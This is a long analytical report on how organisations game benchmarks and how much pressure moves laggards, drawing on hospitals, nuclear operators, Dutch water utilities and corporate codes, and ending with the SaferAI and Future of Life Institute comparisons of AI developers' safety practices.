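*Gaming* means improving a reported result without improving what it is meant to measure. Bevan and Hood studied it in the English National Health Service, where from 2001 the government published a star rating for each organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. The scheme was compulsory and mostly measured results such as waiting times, so its pressures were much stronger than those of a voluntary benchmark.

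One target for ambulance services was to reach 75% of the most urgent emergency calls within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services managed only 40%. In the first year that the target counted towards their rating, even the worst reported nearly 70%. But inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to below eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly around eight minutes, but these services' records had a spike there. Services also disagreed about which calls were most urgent, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in this category and others more than 50%. Even accurate response times were therefore hard to compare.

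Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when performance was measured. Patients seen in that period did wait less, but the figures were a poor guide to the rest of the year. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because patients may misremember how long they waited. A firm could likewise game an assessment by reviving a neglected practice shortly before the assessor visits.

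Pressure to improve a measured result can also harm work that nobody measures. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. An auditor who checked the hospital's figures for new patients would have found them correct.

Despite all this, waiting times probably did improve. In March 2003, England recorded almost no patients waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of England's improvement was genuine. Nicholas Timmins, who wrote about the four countries' health systems, later concluded that the approach had undoubtedly worked and that waiting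 times fell "sharply and steadily", according to an LSE account of Bevan's research. Strong pressure can produce both real improvement and false reports, so evidence of gaming does not prove that a scheme has failed.

### Hospitals with perfect scores

The Leapfrog Group, a coalition of large American companies that buy health care, runs a voluntary survey that is closer to a peer benchmark of practices. In 2004 it began asking hospitals which safe practices from a list they had adopted. It published the results by hospital name and ranked the hospitals in quartiles. It still uses a version of this measure, according to its *Factsheet* (2026).

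Leslie Kernisan and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted deaths. Medical Xpress' *Higher hospital safety rating not associated with lower risk of in-hospital death* (2009) reports that 1,075 urban hospitals completed the 2006 survey, and that the researchers could identify 155 of them in a national database of hospital stays. Those 155 hospitals had about 1.77 million stays, of which 2.09% ended in death. The table shows the death rates adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

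| Safe-practice score | Patients who died in hospital |
|---|---|
| Lowest quartile | 1.97% |
| Second quartile | 2.04% |
| Third quartile | 1.96% |
| Highest quartile | 2.00% |

Patients at hospitals in the highest quartile of scores were no less likely to die than patients at hospitals in the lowest. Three shorter versions of the score did not predict deaths either. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine, Leapfrog responded by pointing to the study's limitations and calling for more research.

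The hospitals may have overclaimed, or they may have reported accurately on practices that do little to prevent deaths. According to a later paper on the Leapfrog Group's website, research had not identified a measurable reduction in deaths from most of the practices and structures in the group's safety score. One exception was staffing intensive care units with specialist physicians. Honest answers might therefore not have predicted deaths any better. Kernisan's team warned against concluding that the practices were unimportant or impossible to measure well.

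Infections are a better test because practices such as hand washing should affect them more directly. A University of Michigan team led by Shawna Smith compared later scores with hospitals' infection rates. The university's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* says that more than half of the hospitals that completed the survey reported perfect performance on all eight practices. The scores had little relation to infection rates or to government penalties for poor results. *Dissecting Leapfrog*, a summary by the US government health agency AHRQ, adds that the scores were not consistently associated with pressure ulcers or falls.

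This is stronger evidence against the scores than the study of deaths. But if more than half of hospitals have the same perfect score, the score can't distinguish between them, which would weaken any correlation even if every answer were true. HealthLeaders reports that Smith's team considered two explanations for the high scores. Hospitals that do well may have been more willing to take part, or participants may have inflated their answers. Smith's team could not tell from the study which explanation was right.

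Many hospitals may also have answered truthfully, but to a question that was too narrow. Jennifer Meddings, the study's senior author, pointed out that the item on hand hygiene covers whether a hospital has particular protocols, not how often its staff wash their hands. A hospital can therefore truthfully say yes even if nobody follows its protocol. This is symbolic adoption, and it can benefit an organisation more than lying. In the example with *B* at 10, suppose that writing a protocol reduces the gain by 1 and that assessors check only whether the protocol exists. Writing a protocol without following it then gives a net gain of 9, compared with 4 for following the practice and 7 for overclaiming at the lower chance of discovery. Better checks on whether the protocol exists would not change this.

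Leapfrog's scoring also discouraged hospitals from admitting gaps. Each hospital's overall safety grade depended partly on how its safe-practice score compared with the average. If nine hospitals report 100 and one reports 90, the average is 99, so the nine are each only 1 point above it, while the tenth is 9 points below. Hospitals that skipped the survey still got a grade, based on public data. Smith's team simulated what would happen if these hospitals took part, and found that those reporting less than perfect scores would probably get a lower grade than if they stayed out, even with good infection rates.

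Under this system, then, a hospital that admitted a gap did worse than one that stayed out. We would expect hospitals with gaps to stay out or overclaim, and both would push the average score closer to perfect. An operator could reduce the penalty for admitting gaps by scoring each hospital against a fixed standard, and perhaps by giving some credit for a gap that the hospital plans to close by a set date.

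### Codes that let companies explain

Some corporate governance codes give companies an honest alternative to compliance. Under the UK's *comply or explain* system, a company can depart from a provision if it says why. A small company might reasonably decide that a rule designed for large boards does not suit it. In the model's terms, a company that explains a gap well should lose little by admitting it.

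*More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports a speech by the chairman of the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, who said that 94% of companies had complied with all, or all but one or two, of the code's provisions in 2014. This figure is a poor guide to how many companies followed any single provision. If every company followed all of the code except the same demanding provision, the figure would be 100% even though no company had adopted that provision.

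Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the governance code rose over the period. Companies that departed from the code had to explain why, but they frequently gave standard explanations. An invented example is "The board considers its present arrangements appropriate." This meets the requirement but gives shareholders nothing they can use to judge the decision. They also found problems with monitoring and enforcement, so companies may have had little to fear from giving a poor explanation.

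Hinks reports that the regulator planned in 2015 to examine explanations more closely. Its November 2020 review still found inadequate reporting against the newer 2018 code, according to the law firm BCLP's *FRC advice on improving the quality of comply or explain reporting*.

Companies may also comply mainly to avoid explaining. An opinion article, the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*, argues that a company departing from any of the 2024 code's 41 provisions risks angering shareholders and the media. It blames this partly on the rise of large index funds, which own shares in thousands of companies and have limited time to discuss each one's reasons. If investors only count departures, a company benefits no more from writing a careful explanation than from using a standard sentence.

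A peer benchmark that lets members mark a practice as unsuitable for them would have the same difficulty. Someone would have to read members' reasons and reject the empty ones. Otherwise, a firm that has not done the work could answer "not applicable".

### Choosing flattering peers

A firm can also make its position look better by choosing whom to compare itself with. Companies often set their chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at a group of peer companies. *Inside the black box* (Faulkender and Yang, 2010) examines the peer groups of 657 large and medium-sized American firms after a new rule required their disclosure. The average group had about 18 companies.

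One study compared each peer that a firm had chosen with the most similar company it had not chosen. It matched companies by industry, size, prominence, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and whether executives had moved between the firm and the other company. At the median firm, chosen peers paid their chief executives 10.7% more than the matched companies did, a difference of about $470,000 a year. The mean difference was 29.3%, because some firms chose peers that paid much more.

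The bias was stronger where the chief executive chaired the board or had been in the job longer, as would be expected if chief executives influenced the choice. But at about 35% of firms, the typical chosen peer paid less than its match. Michael Faulkender told the University of Maryland (2009) that there was gaming but that "it could be much more egregious". Other economists argue that firms choose higher-paying peers because they have to compete for talented executives, and the matching might not fully capture this competition.

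Disclosure did not solve the problem. A later study, Faulkender and Yang's *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?* (2012), followed peer groups for the next three years. Firms had mostly chosen their first disclosed groups before they knew they would have to publish them, so those groups served as a baseline. Afterwards, firms tended to add companies with higher-paid chief executives and drop those with lower-paid ones. The bias did not grow at firms where institutions such as pension funds held a large share of the stock. Publishing the peer group may therefore help only if somebody has the power and the motive to object to it.

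A firm that wants to look good in a safety benchmark would choose weak peers. Faulkender and Yang cite earlier research that found a similar practice in companies' reports to shareholders, where managers chose weak benchmarks that made their own share performance look better. Suppose a software firm sells to health care firms and banks and performs 40 activities, while the average is 35 among health care firms and 50 among banks. It can truthfully tell customers that it performs more activities than the average health care firm, and leave out the banks.

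An operator can prevent this by setting the comparison groups itself before it knows the scores. Some unusual firms will fit poorly in their groups, so the operator may need to let firms appeal. It could also require any member that advertises a favourable comparison to publish its position in the whole pool with it.

### Ways to check the answers

Each way of checking answers leaves something out.

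| Method | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended interviews | Skilled interviewers and many hours of staff time | Rehearsed answers, and practices that staff wrongly believe they follow |
| Requests for evidence | Time to collect documents, and the risk of exposing secrets | Documents that nobody uses or that staff wrote for the assessor |
| Spot checks | Visits, and members' willingness to accept them | False claims at members that nobody visits |
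| Direct tests | Designing tests and keeping them up to date | Anything outside the test, especially if members know it in advance |
| Outcome measures | Reliable data and adjustment for differences in risk | Weak practices that have not yet caused harm |

Open-ended interviews like the BSIMM's make bluffing harder. A manager who is asked "Do you review designs for security flaws?" can bluff by saying yes. If the assessor asks how her team designed its last product, she has to supply details, and the assessor also interviews her colleagues, who may describe the project differently unless they have coordinated their answers.

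The BSIMM team has long distrusted self-assessment, but McGraw gave no figures in the 2016 interview for how inaccurate firms' own scores were. A benchmark operator could measure the inaccuracy with little extra work by asking firms to complete a questionnaire just before their benchmarking interviews and comparing the two sets of answers.

Requests for evidence work best when assessors ask for something that a firm produces only by following the practice. A written security policy doesn't show that the firm follows it. Dated reports from the last three outside tests, with a record of who fixed each flaw, are harder to fake and show that the practice had an effect. Similarly, an auditor could ask an AI developer for its safety test results as well as its testing policy. Firms may refuse to hand over records that describe unfixed weaknesses, so the assessor may have to read them on the firm's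 premises.

Spot checks let an operator examine a few members thoroughly. Bevan and Hood describe how Britain's Audit Commission checked waiting-time data at 41 English hospital trusts in 2002. It found errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Most of the errors may therefore have been honest mistakes, which an operator could correct without punishing anyone. If the 41 had been a random sample, deliberate misreporting could plausibly have affected about 2% to 20% of all trusts.

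The number of checks an operator needs depends on the penalty. In the first example above, *q* had to exceed 0.4 for members to do better by following the practice than by overclaiming. If a visit exposes a false claim four times out of five, the operator has to visit more than half of its members in each cycle. If the loss *F* were 60 instead of 15, visiting slightly more than one in eight would be enough. Members of a voluntary scheme can leave to avoid a heavy penalty, so the operator will probably have to check a large share of them.

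Bevan and Hood recommend making checks unpredictable. They compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. They also favour in-person visits, partly because staff often tell inspectors things that never appear in the data. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, which found that inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee.

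Direct tests can show large differences between organisations that would all report having the same practice. Leapfrog scores hospitals' electronic systems for ordering drugs from 0 to 1 according to how well they catch dangerous orders. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* reports results for 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. The average score was 0.67, and hospitals ranged from 0.30 to 0.97. Systems scored 0.98 on average for drugs to which a patient was allergic but only 0.31 for drugs unsuitable for the patient's age. Giving every hospital with such a system a 1 would have hidden these differences. The test can also show progress over time. According to Medical Economics (2026), the share of hospitals that met Leapfrog's standard for these systems rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025.

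Outcome measures can reveal symbolic adoption without anyone inspecting the practice, as the infection data did for hospitals' safe-practice scores. They are less useful for judging a single organisation. Bevan and Hood point out that about 2% of patients die after surgery, so one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's yearly record. A surgeon who does 50 operations a year would expect one death, and a second would double the rate. They also mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons whose death rates are published become reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain from surgery.

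## Do laggards move without names or penalties?

A laggard can answer every question truthfully, learn that it is behind, and carry on as before. In the incentive model, a firm in a fully anonymous scheme admits its gap but closes it only if the missing practice pays for itself. An operator who wants more than that has to add pressure, and the main options differ in who finds out about the laggard and what the laggard could lose. The table applies them to member J, the laggard in the worked example.

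| Type of pressure | Who learns that J is behind | What J risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised totals | J's own staff, if they compare themselves with the published figures | Nothing from outside |
| Private feedback | J's managers, who receive its results alongside its peers' | Awkward questions from its own board |
| Publication by name | Customers, journalists, competitors and J's staff | Its reputation, and perhaps some business |
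| Consequences | Whoever imposes them, such as an insurer or a regulator | Dearer insurance, expulsion or an inspection |

The BSIMM combines anonymised totals with private feedback. There is little direct evidence on what anonymised totals do alone. Responsible Care came close to using only anonymised totals in its first years, when only a consultant knew each member's progress, and its members did not cut their emissions faster than other firms. The audit-and-feedback trials found a median gain of 2.7 percentage points from private feedback. The added effect of names and penalties is harder to measure because researchers can seldom decide at random which organisations to expose.

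### Public and private reports on Wisconsin hospitals

Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, came close to such an experiment. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published a report on 24 local hospitals. It rated their deaths and complications in areas such as heart and maternity care as better than expected, as expected or worse. It listed the best hospitals at the top of the page and the worst at the bottom. The report went out with the Madison newspaper, and some employers sent it to their staff's homes.

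Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to get either a private report on their own performance or no report. The 24 hospitals in the public report were included because they were in the Alliance's area, so only the comparison between private reports and no reports was randomised. The analysis excluded seven hospitals for lack of usable data.

About nine months later, the researchers asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve.

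| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with low maternity ratings that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |

In obstetrics, the public group was significantly more active than the other two groups combined. The last row shows a very large gap among the laggards, although 88% is only seven hospitals out of eight. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* infers that learning about a problem was not enough to make hospitals act, since those with private reports did less than those with public ones.

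This inference is a little hasty. The private reports also contained less information about how other hospitals had performed, so some of the gap may come from a weaker peer comparison rather than the lack of publicity. The Alliance may also have made its local hospitals more attentive to quality before the report came out. And a hospital whose poor results have just appeared in the newspaper has a strong reason to tell researchers that it is working on the problem.

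Hospital records are better evidence than such answers. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, calculated the ratings again after two years. Of the eight hospitals with low maternity ratings in the public report, only one still had a low rating. In the private group, 10 of 15 still had one, and the share was almost as high in the group without reports, so a private report seems to have made no difference to these laggards. Regression to the mean should have lifted the low-rated hospitals in all three groups, so it can't easily explain why the public group improved so much more.

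A second analysis, which allowed for hospitals' size and for how much their scores varied, found that hospitals with private reports improved significantly more than those with none, and about as much as those in the public report. The two analyses disagreed mainly because of one large regional hospital in the public report, whose rating had fallen from "as expected" to "worse than expected". When Hibbard and colleagues left it out, the public group again improved the most. But omitting a hospital after seeing its result makes an analysis less trustworthy. The study is good evidence that publicity led laggards in Wisconsin to improve, but much weaker evidence that it raised the average more than private feedback did.

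The low-rated hospitals' share of admissions stayed about the same. Most local doctors worked with only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. The hospitals' managers told the researchers that they expected the report to affect their public image but not their market share. The report did affect their image. Before it came out, 40% of the people surveyed could correctly name a poorly rated hospital, compared with 63% of those who had come across the report soon after its release and 46% two years later.

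Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether named reports change people's choices. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a review of research from 2000 to 2020, lists studies of published death rates for heart bypass surgery. In New York, a higher death rate reduced a surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 7–8%, but in Pennsylvania referrals did not shift. *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* compares care at hospitals in a stroke registry. At those that reported their results publicly, 95.2% of patients received all the recommended care, against 92.3% at the others. The gap remained after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, but hospitals that already performed well may have been more willing to publish.

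### How American nuclear operators press each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its ratings from the public but still puts heavy pressure on weak plants. The American nuclear industry founded it in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every utility that runs a nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. According to INPO, the utilities support it because one operator's actions affect all the others, which is also the idea behind the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*.

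INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the system works. INPO and the utilities write the performance criteria together and deliberately set them above what the law requires. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some members work for other utilities, which in 2006 lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits. The team examines operations, maintenance, training and safety culture, and watches the plant's operators do simulator exercises.

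At the end of the visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive and gives the plant a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5. A 5 means the margin of safety is substantially reduced, and by 2007 no plant had received a 5 for over a decade. The team may also pass on impressions too subjective for the written report. The utility then commits to specific corrections, and later teams check whether those corrections have worked.

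The chief executive also comes under pressure from other chief executives. INPO's overall assessments of plants began with a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which it prepared a set of indicators on every station. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists the annual conference of chief executives and peer pressure among the reasons that it works. INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives, and Ellis adds that its members criticise their peers and help to deliver INPO's message. Utilities can also see much of each other's performance data. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), a utility's head office can compare its plants with the whole industry on INPO's digital platform.

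Utilities also face financial pressure. Those that belong to the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have authorised INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer, which reads them for anything that could affect whether it can insure the plant. Ellis lists insurance rates among the things that hold members to account.

If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter up with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance and therefore to keep operating. As of 2007, INPO had never had to do this.

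The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can act whatever INPO decides. It does not automatically receive a plant's rating, because INPO keeps its dealings with each member private. But INPO encourages plants to let the regulator read their evaluations on site. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires the utility to report, INPO must make sure that someone reports it.

INPO therefore doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. Its ratings are kept from the public, as BSIMM scorecards are, but the people who can put pressure on a weak plant know a good deal about it. INPO's experience is evidence that a scheme can put pressure on laggards without publishing their names, but not that private feedback works without that pressure.

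### What the nuclear record can show

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since INPO began. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s generated 63% of the electricity it could have at full power and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant generated more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation exposure and accident rate had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. Rees's book presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

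These figures cannot show how much of this INPO caused, because every American operator joined and there are no non-members to compare them with. The accident at Three Mile Island, which led to INPO's creation, also put the whole industry under scrutiny. Owners had a commercial reason to want fewer shutdowns too, since a plant that runs for more of the year sells more electricity. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes the last two decades of progress not only to INPO but also to the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the regulator's greater attention to risk.

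The same difficulty arises with INPO's smaller programmes. Across the industry, automatic shutdowns caused by main generator faults rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits in 2004 and three years later reported that the trend had levelled off and might be starting to improve, but this could be regression to the mean. INPO also says that utilities now manage their steam generators much better, but acknowledges that many plants had replaced them.

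The system has also missed problems. Neither INPO's visits nor the regulator prevented the serious damage found in 2002 on the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry and attributes it partly to a weak safety culture at the plant. Safety culture is now one of the things its visits examine.

Ellis doubts that other industries can copy INPO. Nuclear operators had been through a single crisis that threatened them all. They used essentially the same technology and had few trade secrets to protect from one another, and most served separate regions, so they competed little. Membership was also less voluntary than it looks. Ellis describes it as the result of an ultimatum. Peers can put much less pressure on a firm that can leave a scheme without consequences.

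### Dutch water companies under the threat of reform

Dutch drinking-water companies are regional monopolies owned by provinces and municipalities, so households can't switch suppliers. A group of the companies first compared their performance in 1991 and kept the results confidential. In 1997 the Ministry of Economic Affairs published a report that suggested privatisation could cut the price of water by 10%. The companies strongly opposed this, and their association set up a voluntary public benchmark of costs, water quality, customer service and environmental impact. The first edition measured performance in 1997 and was published in 1999.

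Economists use the term *sunshine regulation* for schemes that publish each utility's performance, partly to embarrass the worst performers, but leave prices unregulated. In *Is a little sunshine all we need?*, de Witte and Saal (2010) compared utilities' performance before and after one such scheme began, and concluded that it had made them more productive. However, prices fell only moderately and the companies continued to make substantial profits, so much of the gain did not reach customers.

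Estimates of the improvement vary a lot. de Goede, Enserink and colleagues (2016), in *Drivers for performance improvement originating from the Dutch drinking water benchmark*, report that real costs before tax fell from €239 per connection in 1997 to €168 in 2012, or 30%. But costs can also fall because borrowing gets cheaper, even if a company works no better. Blank, Enserink and Van Heezik (2019), in *Policy Reforms and Productivity Change in the Dutch Drinking Water Industry*, estimated that productivity (output relative to the resources used) hardly changed between 1980 and 1998, then grew by about 0.6% a year until 2015, or about 11% in total by my arithmetic. Earlier studies that they cite put the gain in efficiency at 8–12% by 2002 and 23% by 2006.

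Blank and colleagues regard the turning point in 1998 as clear evidence that the benchmark worked. But the association had not yet published the results in 1998, so no company could have read them. The companies may have begun to improve because they knew publication was coming or because they feared privatisation. Both pressures started at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

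In 2003, the government reserved the water supply for public owners, which removed the immediate threat of privatisation. Costs per connection still fell by another 7% by 2006 and by almost 10% more by 2009, so fear of privatisation can't be the whole explanation unless its effects took years to show up in costs. But some threat remained. De Goede and colleagues interviewed people at seven of the ten companies, and all of them said they feared further government involvement. That fear was the closest thing to a penalty, since the benchmark carried no fines.

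The interviewees thought being open to public view had done the most to make their companies improve, followed by learning from other companies. They gave less weight to competition, fear of the government and directors' personal pride. Directors admitted that pride played a part but thought it was a small one at their own companies. De Goede and colleagues point out that people are not very good judges of such motives.

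De Witte and Marques (2009), in *Gaming in a benchmarking environment*, compared utilities in the Netherlands with those in two similar neighbouring regions. Wallonia had only recently started a public benchmark, and Flanders had none. De Witte and Marques concluded that benchmarking seemed to give utilities an effective incentive, but they also found some evidence that utilities were gaming the system to fend off reform and avoid pressure to improve.

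The weakest Dutch water companies seem to have caught up. On a water quality index where 0 is the best possible score and 1 just meets the legal standard, the worst company scored 0.28 in 1997 and 0.08 in 2009. Customers' ratings of service ranged from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 in 1997 and from 7.6 to 7.8 in 2012. However, mergers reduced the number of companies from 23 to 10 over this period, which may explain some of the convergence. If a company that scored 0.28 merged with one of the same size that scored 0.04, the new company would score 0.16, and the worst score would improve without any change in water quality.

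### Outside certification of Responsible Care

Responsible Care eventually added third-party certification, a step towards the enforcement view. The emissions studies cover the years before that, so they are evidence only against a code without outside checks.

Certification provides only part of what Responsible Care lacked. It makes false reporting riskier, but a member that fails certification will change its practices only if it would otherwise lose something, such as its membership or a customer. A certifier can also approve a plant whose emissions are not falling, because the codes do not require particular results.

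A fair test would compare the change in members' emissions and accidents after certification with the change in non-members' over the same period (a difference-in-differences design). It would also have to follow firms that left the association to avoid the certifiers.

### The case for keeping results private

Publicity can damage the relationship between a scheme and its members. In Wisconsin, Hibbard and colleagues met anger and distrust among the hospitals in the public report. Respondents at these hospitals rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 among those who had received private reports. Those at the lowest-rated hospitals trusted the data least. People who distrust the data may put their effort into disputing it. When asked how ratings would improve by the next report, 15% expected improvement only through changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses and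 complications, while 62% mentioned real efforts to improve care.

Other employers met resistance too, as the Alliance had. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied eleven American communities in which employers had produced report cards on hospitals. Some of the report cards led to improvements, but others had less effect because employers and hospitals disagreed about the goals, the methods, the use of financial incentives, and whether to publish the results.

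Members of a voluntary scheme can also stay away. Companies serving 90% of Dutch water connections took part in the benchmark in 2000, but that share fell to 81% in 2003. The figures don't show whether the companies that stayed out feared a bad result. In 2004 the sector itself agreed that every company would take part, and participation was 100% from 2006, several years before the law required it.

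The Drinking Water Act made the benchmark compulsory in 2011. According to *The implications of the mandatory character of the Dutch drinking water benchmark*, a government inspectorate now runs it, and companies have to submit an improvement plan within six months of publication. All seven companies that de Goede and colleagues interviewed disliked the change. They thought the benchmark had turned from a tool for improvement into one for regulation, and that companies might become less willing to share what they knew. Some already withheld details such as what they paid for certain resources. The companies' concerns were still mostly predictions, since only one compulsory edition had taken place, and we would expect companies to dislike regulation whether or not it worked.

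The case for confidentiality is stronger at INPO. Its teams depend on operators talking frankly about their mistakes, and operators would probably say less if they expected their answers to be published. Members also share details of faults and near misses that other plants can learn from. They agree not to pass evaluation reports to outsiders or use the information for commercial advantage, and to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits.

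But the argument for privacy is that members will disclose more and teach each other more, while the argument for enforcement concerns members that know what they should do and don't want to do it. INPO can work privately because its members can't easily leave and have to consider their insurer and regulator. A voluntary scheme without these pressures has to choose between publicity, which may drive some laggards away, and privacy, which may leave them unchanged.

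Hibbard and colleagues suggest that an operator share results privately before publishing them, so that members can first check the data and object to the method. They also think members need to know that another public report will follow within a year or two. In Wisconsin, that expectation may have been enough to prompt improvement. The hospitals were told to expect a second report, and most of the low-rated ones improved, although the Alliance had still not published one by the time of the follow-up study.

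## What comparisons of AI developers' safety practices show

Comparisons of AI developers mostly resemble the public report on the Wisconsin hospitals rather than the BSIMM. Outsiders gather what they can find out about each company and publish a score under its name, so nearly all of these comparisons are named indexes. The developers have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, that could collect its members' answers in confidence. Its list of *Publications*, which runs to 31 July 2026, includes papers on good practice in security and in testing models, but none of the titles indicates a count of how many members follow each practice.

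Some comparisons look mainly at what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists two of these as related work. The first is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers compared how open developers were about their models, with editions in October 2023 and May 2024. The second is a September 2025 summary by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of what companies had written about their own risk management under the Hiroshima process, a voluntary reporting scheme of the G7 governments. A developer can be very open about doing little, so a high transparency score doesn't show that its safety practices are good. The OECD's summary also depends on companies assessing themselves accurately.

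Two other comparisons cover safety practices more directly. One scores developers' promises, and the other grades a mix of promises, conduct and results.

### Twelve safety frameworks and the peer ceiling

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in a study last updated in March 2026. It adapted its 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework that covers a criterion moderately well, with important gaps, gets 50%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

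SaferAI's criteria fall into four groups with equal weight. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, and notes that older industries took decades to develop the practices on its list.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
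| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best of its peers on every criterion. SaferAI computed it by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies had earned on each criterion, multiplying it by that criterion's weight and adding up the results. Suppose there are two companies and two criteria of equal weight. One company scores 90% for its risk committee and 10% for its audits, while the other scores 10% and 50%. Their totals are 50% and 30%, but the peer ceiling is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%.

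The best scores for governance are high, and they come from several companies. G42, a firm from the United Arab Emirates, has the most clearly defined management committee for AI risk. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver score highest for board oversight, and Anthropic for having an executive in charge of carrying out its framework. SaferAI suggests that companies could adopt such arrangements now, since banks and nuclear operators have long had them. The best scores for analysing risks are much lower, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for others to copy.

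The ceiling of 54%, three times the median, probably overstates how much most companies could improve by adopting practices already in use. It is calculated from only the highest score on each criterion, so it includes the graders' most generous mistakes. If all twelve frameworks deserved 25% for some practice and the graders mistakenly gave one of them 50%, the median for that practice would still be right, but the ceiling would be twice as high as it should be. Adding more companies to the comparison can raise the ceiling but never lower it. One company also might not be able to combine all of these provisions, and a practice that suits one company might not suit another.

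Some of the best provisions may also have been easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considered the leading developers. These companies may have good ideas that the leaders have missed, but as SaferAI itself mentions, a company whose models are far from dangerous can also promise strict measures without expecting to need them soon. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

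If a score of at least 50% counts as following a practice, SaferAI's scores give rough adoption rates. By this measure, ten of the twelve companies (83%) have a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Two have a board committee that oversees risk, and one has an executive dedicated to it. None promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. An anonymised benchmark could publish similar counts, though it would need to cover companies' conduct as well as their documents.

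SaferAI scored only the companies' written frameworks, so a score can be too low if a company takes precautions it hasn't written down, or too high if it doesn't take the ones it has. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. A company can also score well with a danger threshold set too high to be useful, because SaferAI checked mainly whether a commitment existed and was specific. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which of these cases applies to a company.

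The figures also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition of its index, from summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance, and information sharing. Besides documents, the indicators cover practices, such as whether a company pays people who find faults in its models' safeguards, and outcomes, such as how its models perform on safety tests and what harm its products have reportedly done.

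The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. A panel of seven outside experts then gave letter grades. Each graded only the domains they knew well and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. The individual grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or one gave a B and another a D.

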